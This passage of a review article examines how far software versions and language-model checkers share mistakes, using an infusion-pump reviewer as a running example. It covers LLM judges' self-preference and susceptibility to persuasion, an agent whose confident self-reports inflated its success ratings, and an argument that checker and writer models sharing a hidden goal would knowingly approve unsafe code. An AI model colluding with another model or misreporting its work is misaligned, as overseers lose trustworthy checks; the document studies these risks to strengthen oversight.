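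The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods, near zero if their difficulties are unrelated, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. The next table adds a method B to the dose screen. Its programs are just as unreliable on average, but they have trouble with ordinary entries.

| | Digit first (90% of inputs) | Decimal point first (10%) | All inputs |
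|---|---|---|---|
| A program from method A fails | 1% | 41% | 5% |
| A program from method B fails | 5.5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Two programs from method A both fail | 0.01% | 16.81% | 1.69% |
| One from each method, both fail | 0.055% | 0.205% | 0.07% |

The mixed pair fails together less often than the 0.25% that independence predicts. Such negative correlation can occur in practice. Bishop describes two reactor-protection programs in which one fault could only produce a wrong 1 and its counterpart only a wrong 0, so the two faults could never make both programs wrong at once. However, Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming negative correlation for a real system. They conclude more modestly that when one correct version is enough to keep the system safe, two different but equally good methods should do better than one method used twice. With majority voting, mixing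 methods can do worse than using a single method.

### Several ways of looking for faults

These models describe programs that fail on inputs, but a later one describes checkers that miss faults, which is the pump maker's situation. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) replaces the input x with a fault i and defines θ_A(i) as the chance that one use of checking method A misses that fault. The mathematics is otherwise the same. Two uses of method A both miss a fault with average probability E[θ_A]² + Var(θ_A), so the second use nearly always helps less than independence suggests. Using two different methods replaces the variance with a covariance, which can be negative.

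They illustrated the model with an experiment on railway signalling software. Researchers planted eight faults in each of two programs. They trained some computer science students to read the code and others to test how the programs behaved, and ended up with 27 readers and 36 testers. Readers missed 42.6% of the faults on average and testers missed 48.3%. The next table gives the share of faults that two people would both miss, across both programs.

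| Pair | Faults both miss | If their misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| Two testers | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| One reader and one tester | 18.9% | 20.6% |

Adding a tester to a first reader was more useful than adding a second reader, even though testers were worse at finding faults overall. The two groups tended to miss different faults. For example, 94% of testers but only 15% of readers missed one fault, while 81% of readers but only 28% of testers missed another.

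The data cover just 16 planted faults, and the best combination depends on which faults a program contains. The covariance was negative in one program and slightly positive in the other. Littlewood and colleagues also estimate that if faults in the labelling of train routes made up half the total instead of a quarter, two testers would do slightly better than one of each. Still, the model is a reason for the pump's maker to look at how its checkers work as well as who built them. Three AI systems that all read the code use the same method, and replacing one of them with a script that types in doses would add a second.

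### Programs written by coding agents

N-version programming remained rare partly because paying several teams is expensive. Coding agents, which are language models with tools to write, run and correct code, have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus used these agents to repeat the 1986 experiment with the original specification. They combined five agent tools with 23 models from several companies and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and went on to the million-input trial.

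Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent (z = 29.2). The excess was much larger among programs written in the same language. The 13 Pascal programs had 419 joint failures, where fewer than three would be expected by chance.

Most of the joint failures came from one mistake. Two of the launch conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If two points are 10 units apart and the third lies 1 unit to the side of their midpoint, a circle of radius 5 contains all three, but the circle through them has a radius of 13. Agents from different vendors made this mistake in all three languages. There were 158 pairs of programs from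 different agent tools in which both programs had failures. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still greatly reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three programs and found that a group failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The worst group failed 419 times, while the worst single program failed 10,469 times. Someone who commissions one program from a randomly chosen agent risks getting a very bad one, and voting removes most of that risk without requiring anyone to know which program is bad.

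Majority voting helped much less with the circle mistake. The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. In that case, a three-program vote fails on those inputs whenever at least two of its programs are among the 18, which happens in 31% of groups. A single program has a 37.5% chance of being among the 18, so voting reduced the average number of failures from this mistake only from about 157 to 131. Most of the overall improvement came from outvoting the worst program, which alone accounted for 218 of the average 387 failures per program.

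Investigating every disagreement would have caught more mistakes than relying on the majority vote. On the same pattern, all three programs make the mistake in only about 5% of groups. In the other groups where the vote is wrong, one program gives the correct answer and is outvoted, so an engineer who investigated the disagreement would have found the mistake.

### A second study, with twelve models

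*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, and the researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. The remaining programs passed every further test for a problem 88% of the time alone, 90% when voting in groups of three and 91% in groups of five.

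Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the gain it would have achieved if failures had been independent, and voting among five achieved 44%. When every program in the group came from the same model, the figures fell to 27% and 24%. Changing the programming language made a smaller difference than changing the model, and changing the wording of the request made very little.

No combination was more reliable than the best single model. The strongest pair reached 97%, while one of its two models reached 98% alone. Similarly, in the launch experiment, none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed. A buyer who knew this in advance would have done better to use one of them than to let three randomly chosen programs vote, but finding it out took a million tests against a reference program.

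This study looks less favourable to voting than Ron and colleagues' result, but the two teams measured different things. The average number of failures falls sharply when voting removes one terrible program. The share of flawless systems, which is closer to what Nogueira and colleagues measured, rose only from 56% to 68% in the launch experiment. Nogueira and colleagues also left out problems that models found very easy or very hard, and did not test the largest models. Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may make fewer mistakes but not necessarily more varied ones. In the contest study, stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but repeated attempts by the same strong model still tended to fail together.

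### Faults in the specification and faults in the builders

Programs can share a fault because their specification is wrong or unclear, or because their builders misunderstand the problem in the same way. Early experiments mostly pointed to the specification. In one German study of reactor software that Bishop reviews, specification faults made up only 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. In another reactor project, with experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland, every fault that remained came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements.

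The launch experiments show that builders can also cause shared faults. Knight and Leveson used a specification that an earlier project had corrected, and they judged that none of the shared faults resulted from it. The forgotten 180-degree case was a gap in the students' geometry. Ron and colleagues say in their summary that many joint failures trace back to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but their detailed analysis treats the circle mistake as an error in the programs. The requirement that three points fit inside a circle is clear enough. Ron and colleagues did find an ambiguity in a rule about comparing angles, which had two readings that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but gave different answers after rounding.

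The structure of the task can add to the overlap. Bishop's example is an output that is true if any of several conditions is true. If a program gets one condition wrong, the error stays hidden as long as another condition is true. Two programs with unrelated errors will therefore fail on the same inputs, when all the other conditions are false. The launch task contains many steps of this kind, and Bishop's analysis suggests they could multiply joint failures by ten or even a hundred. Knight and Leveson's tenfold excess may therefore be higher than most software would produce.

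The remedy depends on why the systems fail together. Builders with different training or methods may avoid a common misunderstanding, but they cannot be relied on to supply a requirement that nobody gave them. Separate teams help expose unclear wording because they may read it differently. In the project with three national teams, five of the seven specification faults affected only one program, so comparing the programs revealed them. If the specification is clear but wrong, all the programs can follow it correctly and give the same wrong answer. Bishop calls this "high conformity to the wrong specification" and suggests introducing diversity at a higher level, for example by adding a protective system that works on a different principle.

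## How far language models share their mistakes

When several coding agents write the same program, their versions often fail on the same inputs. But the pump's maker uses language models as checkers, so it also needs to know how often they give wrong verdicts on the same cases. Researchers have estimated this by giving many models the same questions and comparing their answers with the correct ones. Most of the questions are short, and many are multiple-choice.

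### Wrong answers that coincide

The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a public leaderboard from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, Kim, Garg and colleagues took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option.

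When two models both answered a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random picks among them would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often two models agree on a wrong answer across all questions.

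Random picking is a low baseline for judging how often models share mistakes, because exam writers try to make the wrong options tempting. Even two law students who have never met may choose the same wrong option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model answered correctly.

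Kim and colleagues also estimated which features of a pair of models predict matching errors, holding the other features fixed. Coming from the same company raised the models' agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only leaderboard with that information. Accuracy mattered more. On HELM, agreement rose by about 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, even if different companies had made them.

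These features explained only 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM. One model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. A buyer who picked them as checkers because they came from different companies would not have got independent checks.

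### Similarity and accuracy

Comparing pairs of models fairly is difficult because two accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) to correct for this:

CAPA = (A − C)/(1 − C)

A is the agreement between the two models. A language model gives each option a probability, so for each question, A multiplies the two models' probabilities for every option, adds up the products, and then averages the sums over all questions. C is the agreement that chance would produce. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and every question has m options, then:

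C = a₁a₂ + (1−a₁)(1−a₂)/(m−1)

The first term covers agreement on the correct answer, and the second covers agreement on a wrong one, assuming that each model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. If two models always put all their probability on one of four options and are each right 80% of the time, C is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65%. If they give the same answer to 75% of the questions, CAPA is about 0.28. When there are only two options and two equally accurate models always put all their probability on one, CAPA equals the error correlation ρ.

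Models tend to favour their own output, and Goel and colleagues tested whether using a different model as the judge solves this problem. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions without an answer key. The 39 models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which gave their true accuracy and their CAPA with each judge.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves. Some of this is legitimate, since an accurate judge resembles other accurate models. But after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, similarity and marks still correlated at 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model, from Meta, as 67%. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The study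 does not prove that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody has a reliable way to make a model less similar without also making it worse.

The other main finding is that more accurate models made more similar errors. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with models from other developers in its group. Kim and colleagues found the same with a different measure. If this pattern continues, better checkers will miss fewer faults, but other checkers will be more likely to miss the same ones.

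### Nine judges and a hundred people

Kohli tested a panel of nine judges drawn from seven model families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority label as the correct answer. The average error correlation between judges was 0.39, almost the same as the figure invented for the pump's checkers, and the effective number of checkers was 2.18.

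The judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli estimated that the vote would have been right about 94% of the time if judges with the same individual error patterns had erred independently. All nine judges were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of pairs that all nine got wrong would have been less than one. On 29 of those 51 pairs, they all gave the same wrong label, so the panel's unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time.

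Using judges from different model families helped very little. Pairs of judges from the same company had error correlations of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering also lowered it, to 1.94.

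Human annotators did better on this measure. Kohli estimates that a group of ten people is equivalent to 5.8 independent checkers on the same task, and to 4.0 and 4.8 on two related tasks, where the models' figures were 2.5 and 2.4. These estimates need some caution. Kohli drew ten labels for each item from the pool of a hundred, treating the annotators as interchangeable, rather than following ten people through the test. The majority opinion of the same pool also served as ground truth. A person's careless, random mistakes raise the effective number, because they rarely coincide with anyone else's. The comparison shows that people's errors on this task overlapped less than the models' did, but not that ten people would make a better safety panel.

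Some sentence pairs are ambiguous, so an answer counted as a judge's error may only match the view of a minority of the annotators. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the effective number of judges was still only 2.67.

### Problems that defeat every model

In June 2026 Chen measured the joint failure rate of 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from small open models to the strongest then on sale. All 67 models attempted 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 17 were solved by none of them. The joint failure rate was therefore 5.2%, but with only 17 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. A mistake in the answer key would also count as a failure by every model, so even a few mistakes would noticeably raise the measured rate. In a smaller test, 18 models attempted 63 hard programming problems, and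 five were solved by none of them.

Chen gave 52 models 130 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions from a set called GPQA-Diamond, and every question was answered correctly by at least one model. Chen then removed the answer options from 79 of the questions and asked the models to write their own answers. For ten of the 79 (12.7%), no model gave a correct answer. The five language models that graded these answers may have made some of the same mistakes, but the subject matter had not changed.

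Guessing explains part of the difference. A model that knows nothing about a four-option question is still right a quarter of the time, and the chance that 52 such models all guess wrong is less than one in a million. The members of a large panel therefore almost never all get a multiple-choice question wrong, even when few of them know the answer.

A safety verdict resembles both multiple-choice and written-answer questions. It has a fixed set of answers, so a checker that objected at random would often disagree with a unanimous wrong verdict, though its objections would be worthless. But finding a fault in a pump program is more like writing an answer, because the checker isn't given a list of four possible faults that includes the real one. There is also only one wrong verdict on an unsafe program, so checkers that all miss a fault will all approve it, whereas mathematicians who all fail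 a problem may reveal that something is wrong by giving different answers.

### Two models judging the same claims

The November 2026 study by Gorbett and colleagues comes closer to the pump maker's situation, because its models accept or reject claims. It tests 15 models from five families on five sets of claims, including simple facts, popular misconceptions and statements about a passage of text. The study measures each model's verdict in two ways. The first is the probability that the model would answer "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true. The second is a probe, a simple statistical classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether the claim is true.

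In their own answers, the two models in an average pair both accepted 30.2% of false claims. Much of this came from a general tendency to accept claims. In just over half of the comparisons, the two models accepted so many false claims that some overlap was unavoidable. When Gorbett and colleagues made each model stricter, so that it accepted only as many claims as its probe did, the share of false claims that both accepted fell to 13.3%. A maker who counts approvals may find this bias easier to fix than a shared misunderstanding.

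With probes, false agreement was 9.1%. Almost all of the improvement came from higher accuracy, which reduced the overlap expected by chance from 9.3% to 5.4% of false claims. The extra overlap from correlated errors fell only slightly, from 4.0% to 3.7%.

Gorbett and colleagues then used two types of probe to test the common advice to pair models from different families.

| | Same family | Different families |
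|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, first probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, first probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, second probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, second probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation with both probes, but false agreement fell by less than one percentage point with one probe and rose slightly with the other. Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so reducing it modestly has little effect. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a maker would gain far more by measuring particular pairs than by choosing models from different families. These figures come from probes rather than written answers, but they fit Kohli's findings on written verdicts.

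### The consistency floor

Gorbett and colleagues also applied their method of counting shared contradictions, which gives a minimum rate of false agreement without requiring ground truth. They call this minimum the consistency floor.

A model that wrongly accepts a false claim may also accept its opposite and so contradict itself, or it may reject the opposite, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. False agreement between two models therefore has four parts:

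FA = P(both contradict themselves) + P(first contradicts itself, second flips) + P(first flips, second contradicts itself) + P(both flip)

Only the first part, the consistency floor, needs no ground truth. Without further assumptions, no calculation on the same verdicts can raise it, and the only guaranteed upper limit is the rate at which the two models accept the same claim, true or false.

Suppose the maker asks two checkers whether the pump program reads ".2" as 0.2 units, and separately whether it reads ".2" as something else. If both checkers say yes to both questions, the maker has proof of a shared error. But if both have overlooked the decimal-point fault, they will say yes to the first question and no to the second. Those answers are consistent but wrong, and two good checkers would give the same answers about a safe program.

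Using the models' own answers, the floor caught 71–98% of false agreement, depending on the set of claims. This was mostly because models that say yes too often also contradict themselves often. After Gorbett and colleagues removed this bias towards yes, the floor caught 30–78%. On three of the sets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair accepted together were false, but this could be proved from the floor for only 2–11%. The floor tends to catch a smaller share as models become more consistent. A checker that never contradicts itself can still be wrong, so a low floor is no evidence of safety, though a high one is a good reason to reject a pair of checkers.

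### Why the mistakes overlap

The most common explanation for shared mistakes is that developers train their models on much of the same text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and finds error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping text, similar later training and similar architecture as causes, but tests none of them. Correlated forecasting errors are also weak evidence of shared training, because when an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters will have given it too low a probability, even if they learned from entirely different sources.

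*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) avoids that problem by asking 15 small models to estimate quantities with known values. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.65 after adjusting for extreme cases, and models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. This suggests a cause common to models from different developers, which could be overlapping training text or questions that mislead anyone who lacks the relevant facts. None of these studies tested the effect of shared text directly by training otherwise identical models on separate collections of text and comparing their errors.

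There is less evidence about training on other models' output. Shared ancestry clearly matters in some cases. On HELM, when a Meta model that handles images and the text-only model it was built on both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. Something similar might explain the match between the Google and Writer models, but that is a guess. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to exclude such copying, and still found that more capable models made more similar errors. Their comparison could still include models trained on a competitor's output.

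Some direct but preliminary evidence suggests that similar later training helps explain why models share mistakes. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions, often by similar methods. Goel and colleagues found that the tendency of more capable models to make similar errors was stronger in models with this further training. They also examined Mamba models, which have a different internal architecture, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

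The evidence is mixed on whether models share mistakes because some questions are harder than others. Goel and colleagues saw only a slight rise in similarity on harder questions. Kohli found that how much people disagreed about each item explained 6.8% of the panel's shortfall from independence, or 13.5% with a finer breakdown. However, the items that are hard for people may differ from those that are hard for models.

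Some overlap in models' errors comes from the test itself. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. However, this pattern depended on a single small model.

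A model's repeated answers may agree on a wrong answer simply because the model tends to give that answer to that question. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, repeatedly asked five open models the same questions, taking 32 answers at a time. They calculated how strongly the answers would agree if each were an independent draw from the model's usual mix of answers to that question. The calculation reproduced nearly all of the agreement on wrong answers in all ten tests. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81–93% on science questions and 59–78% on competition mathematics, though the data for that model came from a different procedure.

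The finding concerns repeated answers from one model, so it does not contradict the correlations between different models. It has the same form as Eckhardt and Lee's explanation of why separate programs fail together, with questions in place of inputs. Zhang and colleagues do not establish why a model prefers a particular wrong answer. Whatever the reason, if the pump maker's checker usually overlooks the decimal point, asking it 32 times will produce a large majority for approval.

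### When a second model helps

Different models share only some of the mistakes they make consistently. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected questions on which a mid-sized Qwen model gave the same wrong answer every time it was asked. A larger Llama model consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of them. This is encouraging, but the larger model probably made fewer mistakes overall, and the paper does not report how much overlap chance would produce. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, did compare with chance, and found that models from different providers made the same confident errors more often than chance predicts.

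Panels are also more accurate than a typical member. In *Wavering Oracles* by Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), seven models answered 555 multiple-choice questions. They were right 79% of the time on average, and the most popular answer was right 88.6% of the time. The best model alone reached 95.3%. When Nee and colleagues weighted each model's vote by its reliability on questions with known answers, the panel reached 96.2%.

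Disagreement between models can be more useful than a vote among them. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, used a second model to calculate how improbable the wording of a first model's answer was. On a broad multiple-choice exam, a wrong answer scored as more improbable than a right one 73% of the time. A score based on the first model's own uncertainty separated wrong answers from right ones 59% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The second model did not have to be more capable than the first. However, the test used models of modest size, and on some trivia questions the first model's own uncertainty was the better indicator of error.

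*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes developers who were using one model to translate code and tried a second because of its cost. The two models disagreed about one unit of code, which led the developers to a faulty translation they had already accepted. If the second model had made the same mistake, they would have had no reason to look.

### From short questions to whole designs

A safety review of a pump differs from nearly all of these tests. The checker must read thousands of lines of code alongside a specification, decide what could go wrong and work out whether the program prevents it. It may also run the program. Longer work gives two checkers more chances to approach the problem differently and notice different things, but if both start from the same familiar list of hazards, they may miss the same hazard. Kohli notes that correlations between models' errors could differ for code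 review. Gorbett and colleagues expect that these correlations may be higher when one model judges another's work. In their own tests, they switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that offer it.

The nearest evidence on open-ended judgement comes from teaching. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, asked recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to diagnose why pupils had made mistakes in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the diagnoses two human experts had settled on. The experts had scored 0.59 with each other before discussing their differences, so the models were not especially poor at the task. But the models' agreement with each other made them look much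 better than they were. They also tended to err in the same direction, seeing conceptual misunderstandings where the experts did not.

Error rates on single questions do not translate directly into error rates on whole designs. Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of serious faults, both miss 15%, and missing one fault does not change the chance of missing another. Both would approve a program with three serious faults on first submission only about 0.3% of the time, because both would have to miss all three. But the maker then fixes whatever the checkers report and resubmits the program, and there is a 39% chance that at least one fault remains because both checkers missed it. If they overlook the same faults again, both will approve the repaired program whether or not it is safe. A test of AI checkers for this job would therefore have to plant faults in complete designs, let the maker repair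 what the checkers find, and count the faults that remain when every checker approves.

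## Checkers that favour what they check

The shared mistakes described so far don't require bias. Three AI systems that overlook the dropped decimal point might each have objected if they had noticed it. But a checker can also approve an unsafe pump program for other reasons. It may prefer the program because it resembles the checker's own work, or find the accompanying explanation persuasive. It may also detect the fault and approve anyway, because training gave it the same aim as the model that wrote the program.

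The pump's maker would need a different test for each of these. It could look for preference by putting the decimal-point fault into programs written by the checker's own model and by unrelated models, then comparing how often the checker approves each group. It could look for persuasion by changing the explanation while keeping the program the same. Knowing approval is harder to detect. If a checker correctly answers a separate question about what the pump does with ".2" but still approves the program, it probably didn't just miss the fault, but it may have judged the fault unimportant.

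### Preference for a model's own work

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng asked language models, including GPT-4, to compare news summaries. The models tended to prefer their own, and this preference was linked to how well they recognised their own writing. A model's summaries may really be better than its rivals', so the preference does not prove bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) therefore used tasks with objectively correct answers. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but mostly because those answers were better. Models still favoured their own answers without justification, particularly on tasks where they had done badly.

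A judge that cannot solve a problem may also be guessing when it compares two answers to it, in which case it will often pick its own wrong answer without any favouritism. To allow for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, compared two probabilities:

self-preference = P(judge prefers its own worse answer to a better one) − P(judge prefers another model's worse answer to the same better one)

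A large Qwen model preferred its own wrong answers to competition mathematics problems 54% of the time. It also preferred other models' wrong answers 34% of the time, so only 20 percentage points count as self-preference, a figure based on only 20 problems. Across 37,448 comparisons, controlling for this removed an average of 89.6% of the apparent effect. On the news summaries from the 2024 work, the effect reversed, and GPT-4 favoured its own worse summaries less often than other models' worse summaries.

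About a tenth of the effect therefore remained, and larger models tended to show more of it. Most of the models in that study are now old. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) included newer ones, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Twelve judge models read programs and predicted whether each would pass particular tests, and the researchers ran the tests to check the predictions. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly predict that it would pass if GPT-5 had written the program than if an unrelated model had. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for the largest Qwen model, which was slightly stricter with its own programs.

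GPT-5's ratio of 20 looks alarming partly because GPT-5 judged other models' programs so well. Its false acceptance rate for its own programs cannot exceed 100%, so it wrongly passed at most 5% of the tests that unrelated models' programs failed. GPT-5's rare failures may also be unusually hard to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping programs by how often the twelve judges were right about them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to zero in the easiest.

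Even so, some of this apparent favouritism may be honest error. If GPT-5 misreads a problem, it will write a program based on that misreading and then accept the program for the same reason. Grouping programs by how hard they are for all judges does not remove mistakes particular to one model. Either way, the pump's maker has good reason not to let a model be the only reviewer of its own program. In a test on following instructions, a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

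### Whether hiding the author helps

If a checker favours programs that it recognises as its own, disguising them should reduce that bias. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with five models that judged pairs of answers to reading questions, one right and one wrong. When two words in a judge's own answer were replaced with synonyms, the judges recognised their own answers less often and were less likely to prefer their own wrong answers.

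Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase the competing answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. The judges' preference for their own answers grew, so style was not the whole explanation. With no difference in style, the judges chose the answer they agreed with. For the pump, removing names and rewriting the code might reduce favouritism based on style, but it would not stop a checker from accepting a way of reading decimals that it would have chosen itself.

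A model's rating of an action can depend more on where the action appears in the conversation than on who the model is told wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and other actions, presented either by the user in a new conversation or as something the model itself had just done. Models often rated the same action as safer or more correct in the second case, and in one test they were five times as likely to approve an insecure code change. Merely telling a model that it had written the code had little effect.

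This bias also made models worse at telling good code from bad. When the model rated code in a new conversation, it scored a working piece above a failing one 99% of the time, compared with 89% when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply. Letting models reason for longer did not reliably help. A pump maker that uses the same model to write and review code should therefore at least start the review in a new conversation, which takes almost no effort.

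Telling a model who wrote something can still have a small effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which the model graded records of unacceptable behaviour by an AI system. The model was more lenient by 0.1 points out of 10 when told that the system was Claude rather than another company's model. Anthropic calls this kind of bias a collusion risk, although a difference this small would rarely change a verdict.

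### Persuasion by the maker's explanation

Suppose the faulty pump program comes with a note that cites a safety standard and says a senior engineer has approved the dose screen. The program still drops the decimal point, so a good checker should reject it. Several experiments have varied only this kind of accompanying information while keeping the correctness of the material fixed.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, asked three models to choose between a right answer and a wrong one. They added invented citations and scholarly language to the wrong answers. In other tests, they made the wrong answers sound confident and the right ones hesitant, or gave the wrong answers more professional formatting. The table shows how often the models still chose the right answer.

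| Judge | Invented authority | Confident wording | Professional formatting | Invented authority, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 99.0% | 97.6% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 92.4% | 95.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% | 74.8% |

With invented citations, the weakest judge did about as well as chance. All of these conditions used altered answers, so the judges might have made some of the same errors without the citations. But a warning about false authority fixed many of the errors, which suggests that the citations caused them. Asking Claude to criticise its own verdict afterwards worked less well, correcting 28 of 106 wrong verdicts compared with 62 for the warning. Claude often recognised that a citation was fake and the claim false, but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased.

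Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, ran a similar test on code review, which is closer to the pump. Eight models looked for security faults in identical code presented with reassuring or alarming information. The code's author might be described as a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer, and an earlier review might have called the code safe or vulnerable. On average, the wording of the task shifted verdicts by 33%, the earlier review by 24% and the author by 18%. The shifts were larger for faults that require reasoning about what the code means.

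Alarming information did not make the models better reviewers. They flagged more faulty code, but also more good code, and often called code vulnerable without identifying the actual fault. Some models reacted in the opposite way to information about the author or the earlier review. The models had to explain each verdict in at most ten words, which may have limited their reasoning.

A system's account of its own work can also mislead a judge. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), an AI agent that described its actions confidently received success ratings 20 to 23 points above its true success rate, depending on the judge. The confident style barely changed how often the agent succeeded.

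Some explanations contain information that a checker needs, so withholding all of them would be a poor remedy. A comment might explain that another part of the pump limits the dose. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that, in legal decisions, a judge who never responds to a good argument is as bad as one who always agrees with the best advocate. The pump's maker could ask one checker for a verdict on the code alone and then give the explanation to a different checker, though seeing the first verdict may also sway the second checker.

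### The argument from shared aims

A checker that approves knowingly poses a different problem, because making it better at finding faults would not help. The likelihood ratio of an approval is the chance that a safe program gets approved divided by the chance that an unsafe one does. For the pump's invented rates, it is 9.5, which is why a single approval cut the risk from 10% to about 1.2%. The argument from shared aims then runs as follows:

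1. Training has given the model that wrote the program and the model that checks it the same hidden goal.
2. Approval of the program serves that goal, whether or not the program is safe.
3. The checker acts on the goal, so it approves safe and unsafe programs equally often.
4. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and approval leaves the risk at 10%.
5. Further checkers with the same goal also have a likelihood ratio of 1, so their approvals add nothing.

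The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and even a small chance that they are true matters. If three checkers err independently, their unanimous approval reduces the risk to about 0.013%. A 1% chance that all three share such a goal raises this to about 0.14%, and a 5% chance raises it to 0.65%. These figures assume that the goal does not affect the program itself. If the goal also makes the writing model always produce unsafe programs, a 5% chance of a shared goal leaves a risk of 6.4% after three approvals.

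The second premise is disputable because two models can have goals that are worded the same but conflict. If each wants a high score for itself, and the checker scores points by finding faults, the checker gains by exposing the writing model. They have a reason to cooperate only if both want the same outcome in the world, such as the program's approval. The third premise also requires the checker to pursue that outcome consistently and to judge correctly that approving the program will bring it about.

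### Models that protect other models

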